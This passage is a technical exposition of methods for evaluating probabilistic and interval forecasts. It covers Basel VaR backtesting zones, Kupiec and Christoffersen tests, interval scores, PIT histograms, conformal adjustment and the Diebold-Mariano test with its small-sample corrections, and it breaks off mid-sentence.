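The zones are one-sided, so a bank with no misses is in the green zone even though it fails the chi-squared version of Kupiec's test. A bank with five or six misses is in the amber zone but passes the test. The amber zone therefore requires weaker evidence than a test at the 5% level, and about one in nine correct models falls into it in any given year.

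Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its average VaR by at least 3 to calculate its capital. The multiplier rose to 3.4 for five misses and to 4 for ten or more. The Committee chose increases that would roughly restore 99% coverage. Five misses in 250 days suggest that the reported VaR is really the 98th percentile of losses. Under a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.13 times as large, which raises the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4. In the yellow zone, a bank could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

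The Basel standards still included the zones in August 2026. The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, sets the multiplier at 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2 in the red zone. Banks now apply the multiplier to a capital measure based on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the VaR, but the test still counts misses of the 1% VaR. A bank counts misses separately for its actual and hypothetical results and uses the larger number. A day with missing data also counts as a miss.

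The standards add a test for each trading desk. A desk loses the right to use its internal model if it has more than 12 misses of its 1% VaR or more than 30 misses of its 2.5% VaR in a year. The 12-miss limit is lenient. A desk with a true miss rate of 5% instead of 1% has about a 48% chance of exceeding it if the misses are independent.

Each country or region has to write the Basel standards into its own rules, and several were still revising theirs in 2026. US regulators proposed changes to their market-risk framework in March, according to the OCC's bulletin *Regulatory Capital* (2026). *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes the proposal's main feature as a move from firm-wide models to trading desks. The EU's final reforms were still pending in December, according to Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026).

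The zones apply only to banks that use internal models, and many use the regulators' standard formula instead. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, wrote that temporary relief granted in June had done little to encourage internal models in Europe. In November, Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that risk managers expected the further reforms to bring only a small increase, with a limited number of desks using internal models.

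## What a count of misses cannot detect

Kupiec's test can pass a forecaster who knows nothing about the particular day and reject one who knows a great deal. Take the earlier simulation, in which the outcome is the sum of a signal and some noise, both standard normal. Three forecasters predict it:

- A, the ideal forecaster, knows the signal and reports the correct distribution.
- B, the climatological forecaster, ignores the signal and always reports the long-run distribution.
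- C knows the signal but overstates the noise, reporting a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.

### Right coverage, wrong forecaster

A's and B's 90% intervals miss exactly 10% of the time. C's interval extends 1.645 × 1.5 = 2.467 to each side of the signal, and the noise stays within that distance 98.6% of the time. Over 250 days, A and B average 25 misses and C averages 3.4. Kupiec's test rejects when there are 16 or fewer misses, or 35 or more, so it almost always rejects C and rarely rejects B.

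The CRPS ranks them differently. A's expected score is 0.564 and B's is 0.798. For C, the formula for a misjudged spread gives √(2/π)·√(1.5² + 1²) − 1.5/√π = 0.592. C is therefore 5% worse than A, and B is 41% worse.

B passes because Kupiec's test checks only unconditional coverage, the long-run share of misses. B's interval misses 2% of the time when the signal is 0 and 37% when it is 2. The miss rate averages 10% over all days, but anyone who knows the signal can tell when B is likely to miss. C's fault is also much easier to repair, because dividing its standard deviation by 1.5 gives A's forecast, while B can't improve without new information.

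*DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) proves a general version of B's result. The researchers tested 11 AI models that generate video of how a road scene might continue. Each model generated 16 continuations of each of 200 recorded scenes, and the researchers ranked the real outcome, such as the gap to the car ahead, among the 16 generated values. If the generated values follow the real distribution, all 17 ranks are equally likely in every scene, so the outcome falls outside the range of the 16 values 2/17 of the time, or 11.8%. The proof shows that a forecast that ignores the scene and draws from the pooled outcomes of all scenes also gives equally likely ranks.

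All 11 models failed the test, with 28% to 61% of outcomes outside the generated range. Yet nine of them had a better CRPS than the climatological forecast, which would have passed. Like C, these nine were informative but had the wrong coverage, although they were overconfident and C is too cautious.

### Pricing width against misses

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, judges an interval by its width and its misses together. For an interval from l to u with a stated miss probability of α, it is

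(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside).

For a 90% interval, each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. The demand interval from 7,178 to 8,822 MW scores 1,644, its width, if demand falls inside it. If demand is 8,900 MW, the score is 1,644 + 20 × 78 = 3,204.

The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so it is proper. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by 1 MW adds 1 to the score every day and subtracts 20 on days when demand is above it, so the change lowers the average score only if demand exceeds the upper end more than 5% of the time.

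To find the three forecasters' expected scores, let r be half the interval's width divided by s, the true standard deviation of the errors. The expected distance outside the interval is then 2s[φ(r) − r(1 − Φ(r))]. For A, r is 1.645 and the distance is 0.042, which gives a penalty of 0.84. B's interval and errors are both √2 times as large as A's, so its expected score is too. For C, r is 2.467 and the distance is 0.004.

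| Forecaster | Coverage | Width | Cost of misses | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 | 0.564 |
| B | 90.0% | 4.65 | 1.18 | 5.83 | 0.798 |
| C | 98.6% | 4.93 | 0.09 | 5.02 | 0.592 |

The interval score ranks C ahead of B, even though B does better on coverage and average width taken separately. B misses more often, and its misses fall, on average, almost twice as far outside the interval. C is 22% behind A on the interval score, compared with 5% on the CRPS, because the interval score depends only on the outer quantiles, where an error in the spread matters most.

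### Misses that cluster

If the signal in the example is independent from day to day, so are B's misses, and no test that uses only the sequence of misses can detect B's fault. But signals such as market volatility tend to persist. If the signal has a correlation of 0.9 with its value the day before, B misses about 22% of the time after a miss and 9% of the time otherwise, so its misses cluster even though coverage is still 90%.

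Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most evaluations tested only unconditional coverage and assumed a constant error variance, even when it clearly changed. He proposed treating the sequence of misses as a Markov chain, in which the probability of a miss depends on whether the previous forecast missed. The evaluator counts four kinds of consecutive pairs. Let n₀₁ be the number of times a miss follows a hit, n₁₁ the number of times a miss follows a miss, and so on. The estimated miss probabilities are

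after a hit: π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁)

after a miss: π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁)

overall: π = (n₀₁ + n₁₁)/(n₀₀ + n₀₁ + n₁₀ + n₁₁).

The independence test compares the likelihood of the data under two separate probabilities with the likelihood under one:

LR_ind = 2[n₀₀ ln((1 − π₀₁)/(1 − π)) + n₀₁ ln(π₀₁/π) + n₁₀ ln((1 − π₁₁)/(1 − π)) + n₁₁ ln(π₁₁/π)]

If the two probabilities are really equal, LR_ind approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test rejects above 3.84. This test says nothing about whether the overall miss rate is right. Christoffersen's joint test therefore adds Kupiec's statistic, calculated without the first day, which has no predecessor:

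LR_cc = LR + LR_ind

The joint test has two degrees of freedom and rejects above 5.99.

Suppose 25 of 250 forecasts miss, the number expected of a 90% interval, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. Seven of the misses follow a miss and 18 follow a hit, so the miss rate is 28% after a miss and 8% after a hit. LR_ind is 7.45, and both of Christoffersen's tests reject the forecasts. If only five misses followed a miss, close to what B would produce with the persistent signal, LR_ind would be 2.54 and both tests would pass the forecasts. One year of data is often too little to detect clustering of that strength.

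*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (Alswaidan, Jin and Varner, 2026) uses simulations to measure the power of these tests over 572 trading days. Each setting has 5,000 simulated sequences of misses, with the right overall miss rate but a chosen correlation between misses on consecutive days. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% significance level when that correlation was 0.2.

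| Test | 5% VaR | 1% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Independence | 86.9% | 51.3% |
| Joint | 83.9% | 42.6% |

The clustering in these sequences is strong. For a 1% VaR, a correlation of 0.2 means a 21% chance of a miss on the day after a miss. More than half the time, the joint test still fails to reject, because 572 days contain only about six misses.

With so few misses, the result of the independence test can depend on a single pair of consecutive misses. One model that Alswaidan and colleagues tested on a US stock fund had six misses of its 1% VaR, close to the expected 5.7. The independence test rejected the model because its statistic, LR_ind, was 3.97, just above the critical value. One pair of consecutive misses is enough to produce that number. The joint test did not reject the model, since its statistic was 3.98, well below the critical value of 5.99.

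The joint test has less power against clustering than the independence test because it also tests for a wrong miss rate. Campbell simulated a 5% VaR with correct overall coverage, where the miss rate was 20% after a miss and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of data, the independence test detected the clustering 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

### Dependence at longer lags

Christoffersen's tests compare only neighboring forecasts. Campbell points out that the tests have no power to detect a pattern in which a miss makes another more likely a week later but not the next day. Volatility that varies with the time of day causes a related problem. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, studied intraday returns on FTSE 100 futures and concluded that the Markov-chain approach was inappropriate when volatility was periodic. They used a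 regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's.

An evaluator can also study the time between misses. If misses are independent, the chance of one in the next ten days doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. Campbell reports that in one setting, a test of this kind by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the Markov test.

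The standard version of Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli's dynamic-quantile test, which Alswaidan and colleagues ran, regresses each day's miss indicator, minus α, on a constant, the indicators of the four previous days and the day's VaR forecast. If conditional coverage is correct, nothing known in advance helps predict a miss, so all six coefficients should be zero. An evaluator can add any other variable known when the forecast was made. Adding the size of the signal would expose B even if the signal were independent from day to day.

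Two versions of the researchers' own model each missed the 1% VaR nine times and got identical results on Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests, with a joint p-value of 0.14. The dynamic-quantile test gave p-values of 0.056 for one and 0.017 for the other. Alswaidan and colleagues describe this test as more powerful than Christoffersen's, but their simulation didn't include it. With only nine misses, the test's chi-squared approximation may also be poor, so simulated critical values would be safer.

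### How dependence distorts Kupiec's test

Clustering makes the number of misses more variable than Kupiec's test allows for. If the correlation between neighboring misses is ρ and falls to ρ², ρ³ and so on at longer lags, the variance of the count grows by a factor of

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.2 the factor is 1.5. The statistic z then has a standard deviation of √1.5 instead of 1, so it exceeds 1.96 in absolute value about 11% of the time instead of 5%. The simulated rate of 9.4% over 572 days is close to this.

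For one-step-ahead forecasts, such a rejection is partly fair, because clustering is a real fault. But the evaluator may misread it and widen intervals that already have the right average coverage.

For forecasts several steps ahead, dependence between misses is normal even when the forecasts are perfect. Suppose a price moves by an independent, normally distributed amount each day, and a forecaster issues a correct 90% interval every day for the price five days later. Monday's forecast error is the sum of the next five daily moves, and Tuesday's error shares four of them. One large move can therefore push five consecutive outcomes outside their intervals. The correlation between misses is 0.44 for forecasts issued one day apart, then 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03, and zero from five days on. The variance of the count is about 2.6 times the value that Kupiec's test assumes, so the test rejects this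 perfect forecaster about 22% of the time. The dependence caused by this overlap would also count against the forecaster in Christoffersen's independence test.

The evaluator can avoid the overlap by testing only every fifth forecast, since ideal forecasts k steps ahead are dependent only up to k − 1 steps apart, as Gneiting and colleagues note. This discards four fifths of the data. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep all the forecasts and estimate the larger variance.

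Electricity markets present a similar problem, because forecasters predict the next day's 24 hourly prices at once and one surprise can affect many of them. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) therefore applies Kupiec's test to each hour separately and reports the share of hours that pass. Even if all 24 sets of intervals were correct, about one would fail on average at the 5% level.

### Errors that cancel

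A total count also cannot show whether the misses are mostly on one side. Suppose demand has a mean of 8,000 MW and a standard deviation of 500 MW, but a forecaster reports a mean of 7,750 MW and a standard deviation of 559 MW. The 90% intervals miss 10% of the time, as they should, but demand is above them on 9% of days and below them on 1%. A grid operator who relies on the upper end expects demand to exceed it on only 5% of days. Testing each end separately against a 5% miss rate exposes the bias.

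Errors under different conditions can also cancel out. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) compared forecasts of hourly British prices over a full year. Their benchmark, a regression on many past prices and other variables, had the best overall coverage of any model, with 89.3% of prices inside its 90% intervals. But those intervals contained only 6% of prices above £200 per megawatt-hour.

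The 6% is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it looks, because grouping the hours by outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Of the highest 5% of outcomes in the three-forecaster example, A's intervals contain about 60%, B's contain none and C's contain about 91%, so C looks better than A. Grouping the hours by forecast price would avoid this problem. The overall scores are stronger evidence against the benchmark. A combination of a neural network and a forest of decision trees, whose intervals contained 65% of the high prices, had a 19.8% lower CRPS and a 38.1% lower interval score than the benchmark.

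### One level or the whole distribution

Suppose outcomes follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and a forecaster uses a normal distribution scaled so that its 90% interval contains exactly 90% of outcomes. The 50% interval then contains 57% of outcomes, and the 99% interval misses 2.9% of them instead of 1%.

Testing several levels would reveal this, and the probability integral transform (PIT) covers every level at once. The PIT value of an outcome y is F(y), the probability the forecast gave to values up to y. If the forecasts are correct and continuous, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An outcome exceeds the forecast's 0.95 quantile exactly when its PIT value exceeds 0.95, so the PIT values identify the misses at every level. Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, explain that before 2013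 US banks reported only the misses of their 99% VaR to regulators, and that new rules then required them to report a PIT value for every trading day.

Evaluators usually plot PIT values as a histogram with 10 or 20 bars. A U shape often means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias. C's histogram has a hump. Its central bars are about 50% too high, and the two outermost of its 20 bars together hold 1.4% of outcomes instead of 10%.

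B's histogram is flat, so the PIT doesn't solve the original problem. Gneiting and colleagues also describe a forecaster, devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, whose forecasts are all wrong. Each forecast uses the signal but is, at random, 0.5 too high, 0.5 too low or too wide. These errors almost cancel in the histogram. In their simulation, the forecaster's 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes, but its CRPS was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the ideal forecaster.

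PIT values also help detect a risk model that reacts too slowly to volatility. With such a model, PIT values near 0 or 1 tend to cluster in volatile periods. The values may still show no correlation over time, because gains and losses are mixed together. Gordy and McNeil therefore look for correlation in |2P − 1|, which is large when the PIT value P is near either 0 or 1.

### Estimated parameters

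Forecasters usually have to estimate the parameters of their distributions, and the estimation error can make Kupiec's test reject a model of the right form. Suppose outcomes are independent and normal, and a forecaster estimates the mean and standard deviation from 250 days, then keeps the resulting 90% interval fixed for the next 250. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 4.5%, which moves the true miss rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Because the same error affects every day of the test, it raises the variance of the count by 64%, and the test rejects about 13% of the time instead of 5%. The rejection rate falls with a longer estimation period and rises with a longer test period.

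Whether those extra rejections are mistakes depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator is judging the intervals as issued, the rejections are correct, because the miss rate really was different from 10%. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model has the right form, the test needs a correction. Gordy and McNeil cite several corrections, including one that Juan Carlos Escanciano and Jose Olmo proposed in 2010, but note that they generally require knowing the model and how the forecaster estimated it. A bank regulator usually doesn't know this, so Gordy and McNeil hold banks to the standard of a perfectly estimated model in their own tests.

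### Coverage by construction

Some methods adjust intervals until they reach the target coverage. The best known, conformal prediction, measures a model's errors on data not used to fit it. A 90% interval then extends on each side of the forecast by roughly the 90th percentile of the absolute errors. If the order of the data carries no information, coverage is at least 90% on average, however poor the model is.

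Adaptive versions drop that assumption by correcting the interval as outcomes arrive. In a simple form, the forecaster adds w to each end, raises w by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowers it by ηα after a hit. Over T days, these steps add up to

change in w = η × (number of misses − αT).

If w stays within a range of width R, the number of misses can differ from αT by at most R/η. If the step size η is 50 MW and w varies by no more than 400 MW, 90% intervals will have between 92 and 108 misses over 1,000 days. Kupiec's test rejects only if there are 81 or fewer misses, or 120 or more, so these intervals can't fail it.

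Passing the test after such an adjustment confirms that the adjustment worked but gives little information about the forecasts. In an extreme case, a forecaster could pick one day in ten at random, issue a single number as the interval that day, and issue an interval covering every possible outcome on the other days. Coverage is 90% and the misses are independent, so Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests reject this forecaster no more often than a correct one. The interval score detects the problem because it penalizes the enormous widths.

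For the British prices, Agrawal and O'Sullivan found that conformal adjustment corrected overall coverage but did not improve the interval score. It raised coverage of prices above £200 to only 19%, because it applied the same correction to every hour and so did not indicate when a spike was likely.

Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024), in *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, got better results when they corrected the two ends of the interval separately. They evaluated forecasts of German prices over 554 days using coverage, hourly Kupiec tests, the interval score and the pinball loss. The table shows results for their 80% intervals, with the pinball loss averaged over the deciles.

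| Method | Coverage | Interval score | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 75% | 17.71 | 1.474 |
| Conformal, same width on easy and hard days | 79% | 20.27 | 1.549 |
| Quantile network with adaptive correction | 80% | 17.45 | 1.459 |

The first two rows resemble the choice between C and B. Over 554 days, an hour with 75% coverage fails Kupiec's test and an hour with 79% coverage passes. The quantile network still has a much better score because its intervals adapt to the day. The adaptive correction fixed the network's coverage and slightly improved both scores.

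In three Italian regions, the uncorrected quantile network also had lower coverage and a better interval score than the simple conformal method, but its advantage was only 1% to 3%. Differences that small could be due to chance, and Brusaferri and colleagues used the Diebold-Mariano test to check them.

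## The Diebold-Mariano test, step by step

One forecaster can have a lower average loss than another just by being lucky in the test period. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, compares two forecasts of US inflation. The mean squared error is 1.80 for the forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) and 1.92 for the one derived from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The survey forecast has the lower error in this sample, but one method would come out ahead by chance even if both were equally accurate. The Diebold-Mariano test compares the gap of 0.12 with the gaps that chance could produce.

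### From two losses to one statistic

The evaluator first subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's on every occasion. The result for occasion t is the loss differential:

dₜ = loss of forecaster 1 − loss of forecaster 2

Any loss will do, including squared error, the interval score and the CRPS. If two forecasts of tomorrow's demand have CRPS values of 150 and 120 MW, the differential for that day is 30 MW. The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero. To test it, the evaluator averages the differentials over all T occasions and divides the average, d̄, by its standard error:

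DM = d̄ / √(V/T)

V is the long-run variance of the differentials, which equals their ordinary variance if they are uncorrelated over time. If the null hypothesis is true and T is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects at the 5% level when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. An evaluator can get the same statistic by using standard software to regress the differentials on a constant, with standard errors that allow for serial correlation.

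Suppose Diebold's example has 200 forecasts, with normal errors that are independent over time. The squared errors then have standard deviations of 2.55 and 2.72. If the two forecasters' squared errors were uncorrelated, the differential would have a standard deviation of 3.72, and DM would be only 0.46. But the same surprises usually increase both forecasters' errors. If their squared errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the differential falls to 0.85 and DM rises to 2.00, which is just significant.

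The test uses only the losses, so it works for forecasts from surveys, market prices and expert judgment, even if the evaluator doesn't know how they were made. Forecasts from fitted models can require extra conditions.

### What the test assumes

The one assumption Diebold states is that the differential has the same expected value on every occasion, that the covariance between two differentials depends only on how far apart they are in time, and that the variance is positive and finite.

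These conditions alone don't guarantee a valid test. Suppose a coin toss before the first forecast fixes the differential at either +1 or −1 for every occasion. Its expected value is always zero, and its variance and all its covariances are 1, so it meets all three conditions. But its average is +1 or −1 however many forecasts the evaluator collects, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis every time.

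The test therefore also needs a central limit theorem to hold, so that the average of many differentials is approximately normally distributed around its expected value. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) lists this requirement along with weak dependence, meaning that two differentials become less related as the time between them grows. With heavy-tailed losses, the normal approximation may become accurate only with far more forecasts.

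Diebold argues that the assumption is often a good approximation, even when the losses are unstable. If inflation becomes harder to predict over time, both forecasters' losses may drift upwards, but a drift that affects them equally cancels in the differential. The evaluator can look for remaining problems by plotting the differentials, calculating their autocorrelations, and testing for trends and sudden breaks.

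### Why the differentials are correlated

Let h be the forecast horizon, counted in intervals between forecasts. In the earlier example of daily forecasts for a price five days ahead, h is 5. Even an ideal forecaster's errors can be correlated when the forecasts are less than h intervals apart, because those forecasts cover some of the same price moves. Errors at least h intervals apart are uncorrelated, because an ideal forecaster already knows the earlier error when making the later forecast and uses any information in it.

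For this reason, Diebold and Mariano suggested counting correlation only up to lag h − 1. This works if the differentials have the same correlation pattern as an ideal forecaster's errors, but a poor competitor can make the correlation last much longer. Compare the ideal forecaster, A, with the climatological forecaster, B, from the earlier simulation, and suppose the signal again has a correlation of 0.9 with its value the day before. B's expected squared error exceeds A's by more when the signal is far from zero, and the signal tends to stay there for several days, so the differentials are correlated too. Their correlation at lag 1 is 0.27, and their long-run variance is 3.8 times their ordinary variance. For these one-day-ahead forecasts, the rule uses the ordinary variance, which makes the standard error about half of what it should be.

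Survey data have the same problem. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) compared the SPF with a forecast of no change. For current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016, the differentials had an autocorrelation of 0.67 at lag 1, mainly because the errors of the no-change forecast were persistent. Allowing for the autocorrelation reduced the test statistic to 1.81, from 2.83 with the ordinary variance, which looks like strong evidence for the survey.

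### Two estimates of the long-run variance

Let γ₀ be the variance of the differentials and γⱼ their autocovariance at lag j. The long-run variance is

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …).

The evaluator can't include every lag, because a sample contains few pairs of observations separated by long lags. Diebold and Mariano's rectangular estimator gives full weight to the lags up to h − 1 and none to the rest. The Bartlett estimator's weights fall linearly with the lag, with lag j weighted by 1 − j/(m + 1), where m is the last lag included.

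Suppose an evaluator has 100 forecasts with h = 2, a mean differential of 0.05, a variance of 0.04 and a first autocovariance of 0.016. The rectangular estimator gives a long-run variance of 0.04 + 2 × 0.016 = 0.072. The Bartlett estimator with m = 1 gives lag 1 half weight, so its estimate is 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.056. The table also includes a small-sample correction, explained below.

| Method | Long-run variance | DM | p-value |
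|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore correlation | 0.040 | 2.50 | 0.012 |
| Bartlett | 0.056 | 2.11 | 0.035 |
| Rectangular | 0.072 | 1.86 | 0.062 |
| Rectangular with 1997 correction | 0.072 | 1.84 | 0.069 |

The first two methods reject equal accuracy at the 5% level and the last two don't, although all four use the same losses. If the correlation stops at lag 1, the rectangular estimator is better because the Bartlett estimator leaves out half of the lag-1 autocovariance. Adding lags would bring the Bartlett weight on lag 1 closer to 1 but make the estimate noisier.

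The evaluator should also check how the software counts lags. In the formula above, setting m to 1 gives lag 1 half weight. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes an R package in which a Bartlett bandwidth of 1 gives lag 1 no weight.

### The 1997 correction

In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by a factor that depends on T and h:

corrected DM = DM × √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

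They also recommended taking critical values from the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the factor is √0.9702 = 0.985, which reduces DM from 1.86 to 1.84, and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 1.98.

The correction is needed because the evaluator measures autocovariances around the sample average, which fits the data more closely than the unknown true mean does. The estimates are therefore too low on average. If the differentials are independent with variance σ², the expected value of γ₀ is σ²(1 − 1/T), and that of γⱼ is −σ²(T − j)/T² instead of zero. Summing these through lag h − 1, with each γⱼ counted twice, gives σ² times the fraction inside the square root, so in this case the factor exactly removes the bias in the variance.

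The bias is tiny for 100 forecasts made two steps ahead. For eight forecasts made six steps ahead, the variance estimate averages only 9% of the true value, so the correction reduces the DM statistic by more than two thirds.

### When the variance estimate is negative

The rectangular estimator can also give a negative variance. Suppose four differentials are alternately 1 above and 1 below their average. Their variance is 1 and their first autocovariance is −0.75, so for h = 2 the estimate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The standard error would be the square root of a negative number, so the evaluator can't calculate DM. The Bartlett estimate is 0.25 in this example, and it can never be negative because it is proportional to a sum of squares.

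Diebold and Mariano knew about this problem but expected it to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found it common at longer horizons. The table shows how often the estimate was negative in 10,000 simulations of each case, when the two forecasters were equally accurate and had independent errors.

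| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| h = 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| h = 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Correlated errors made negative estimates somewhat less common. But about a third of the estimates were still negative in a simulation based on a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts twelve quarters ahead.

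Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and always leads to rejection. Harvey and colleagues compared this with four alternatives. The next table shows their results for 16 six-step-ahead forecasts, tested at the 10% level. Power is the rejection rate when one forecaster's errors had seven times the variance of the other's, after adjusting each test to have the correct size.

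| Method | False rejections, independent errors | False rejections, strongly correlated errors | Power, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if negative | 34.0% | 27.7% | – |
| Don't reject if negative | 12.3% | 15.6% | 44.1% |
| Use the ordinary variance if negative | 14.5% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| Use the Bartlett estimate if negative | 19.6% | 21.8% | 50.6% |
| Use the fixed-m test in every case | 9.2% | 11.8% | 63.2% |

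The fixed-m test, which doesn't use the rectangular estimator, had the most accurate size and the highest power. But for one-step-ahead forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend the 1997 version. At that horizon, it uses only the ordinary variance, which can't be negative, and its power with 16 forecasts was 82%, compared with 66% for fixed-m. This advantage depends on one-step differentials being uncorrelated, which was true in the simulation but not for the SPF's unemployment forecasts.

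### Critical values for a noisy standard error

Comparing the test statistic with the usual critical value of 1.96 treats the long-run variance as known. In a small sample, the estimate of this variance can be far off, and an estimate that is too low makes an ordinary difference look significant. Fixed-smoothing methods, such as fixed-m, use larger critical values to allow for this error.

The fixed-b method uses the Bartlett estimator and sets the critical value according to b, the ratio of the bandwidth M to the number of forecasts. In this method, the weight on lag j is 1 − j/M. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the critical value is approximately

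1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

Coroneo and Iacone set M to the square root of T, rounded down. With the 100 forecasts in the worked example, M is 10 and the critical value is 2.26. If the autocovariances beyond lag 1 were all zero, DM would be 1.91, well short of significance.

The fixed-m method measures slow movements in the differentials by fitting waves to them. The first wave completes one cycle over the whole sample, the second completes two, and so on up to m. Large slow waves mean the differentials drift for long periods, which makes their average less certain. Each wave has a sine part and a cosine part, so the variance estimate averages the squares of 2m terms. DM therefore approximately follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to the cube root of T, rounded down. For 100 forecasts, m is 4 and the critical value is 2.31.

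In their simulations of one-step-ahead forecasts, a 5% test using the ordinary variance rejected 13% of true null hypotheses when there were 120 forecasts and the errors were strongly correlated. Both fixed-smoothing tests rejected close to 5%, even with 40 forecasts. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, also found that fixed-smoothing tests rejected true nulls at the correct rate when the forecasts were whole distributions.

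Shin and Schor tested forecasts twelve steps ahead in simulations where the differentials stayed correlated well beyond lag h − 1. One forecaster always predicted zero, the other predicted the average of recent outcomes, and both had the same expected squared error. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level.

| Variance estimate and critical value | 75 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
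|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, normal | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Rectangular, 1997 correction | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Bartlett with few lags, normal | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Bartlett with more lags, normal | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Bartlett with more lags, fixed-b | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The last two tests use the same statistic, so the fall from 11.8% to 5.2% comes entirely from the larger critical value. After Shin and Schor adjusted every test to have the correct size, fixed-b had at least as much power as the rectangular version in all the cases they summarize. With 75 forecasts, though, no version detected the difference in accuracy more than 13% of the time.

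The choice of bandwidth still matters. Shin and Schor compared the SPF's forecasts of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast, using 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test gave a statistic of 2.79 and rejected equal accuracy. The fixed-b test with a bandwidth of 9 gave 2.26, below its critical value of 2.64, so it did not reject. It rejected only for bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3, which leave out most of the autocorrelation. An evaluator who tries several bandwidths and reports the most favorable one will reject too often. It is safer to choose the bandwidth before seeing the results and report how much the conclusion depends on it.

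Fixed-smoothing methods also fail if the differentials are extremely persistent. Coroneo and Iacone (2024) show that the test loses power as persistence grows and, beyond a certain point, rejects true null hypotheses too often. It may therefore be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark with persistent errors than to show that it beats a competent rival. In their example, a simple statistical model forecast euro-area inflation better at short horizons than a constant forecast of 2%, but the test did not reject equal accuracy. They suggest a unit root test, which checks whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed mean, as a warning before the Diebold-Mariano test.

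### Four versions on the same survey forecasts

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, tested how much these choices matter for 80% intervals. They built intervals for annual US output growth and inflation from past forecast errors, then used the interval score to compare them with intervals from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their intervals had an average score of 4.07 for growth and 2.66 for inflation, compared with 4.48 and 3.35 for the survey's intervals.

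At each of eight horizons, from about six weeks to almost two years, they had only 36 to 42 annual forecasts. They ran four versions of the test:

- a standard estimator for autocorrelated data that chooses the number of lags from the data
- the rectangular estimator with the 1997 factor
- a fixed-smoothing test that fits cosine waves and uses a t distribution with four degrees of freedom
- an ordinary t-test that ignores autocorrelation

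The versions mostly agreed. They differed most for output growth at horizons of roughly 20, 33 and 46 weeks, but even there every test rejected equal accuracy at the 10% level except the cosine test at 46 weeks. The cosine test tended to give the largest p-values, partly because its critical value at the 5% level is 2.78.

Krüger and Plett also averaged the score differences over all eight horizons, which left 33 years with complete data. For inflation, every version of the test gave a p-value of 0.001 or less. For output growth, the p-values were 0.050, 0.047, 0.192 and 0.055, in the order listed above. The evidence on inflation is therefore convincing with every version, while the evidence on growth is borderline at best. Krüger and Plett found only small or moderate autocorrelations, estimated them imprecisely, and concluded that it was not obvious which version was best for these data.

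### How many forecasts the test needs

To have 80% power at the 5% level, the test needs a true mean differential about 2.80 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 reach the critical value, and another 0.84 ensure that the statistic exceeds it four times out of five. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √T, so the required number of forecasts is

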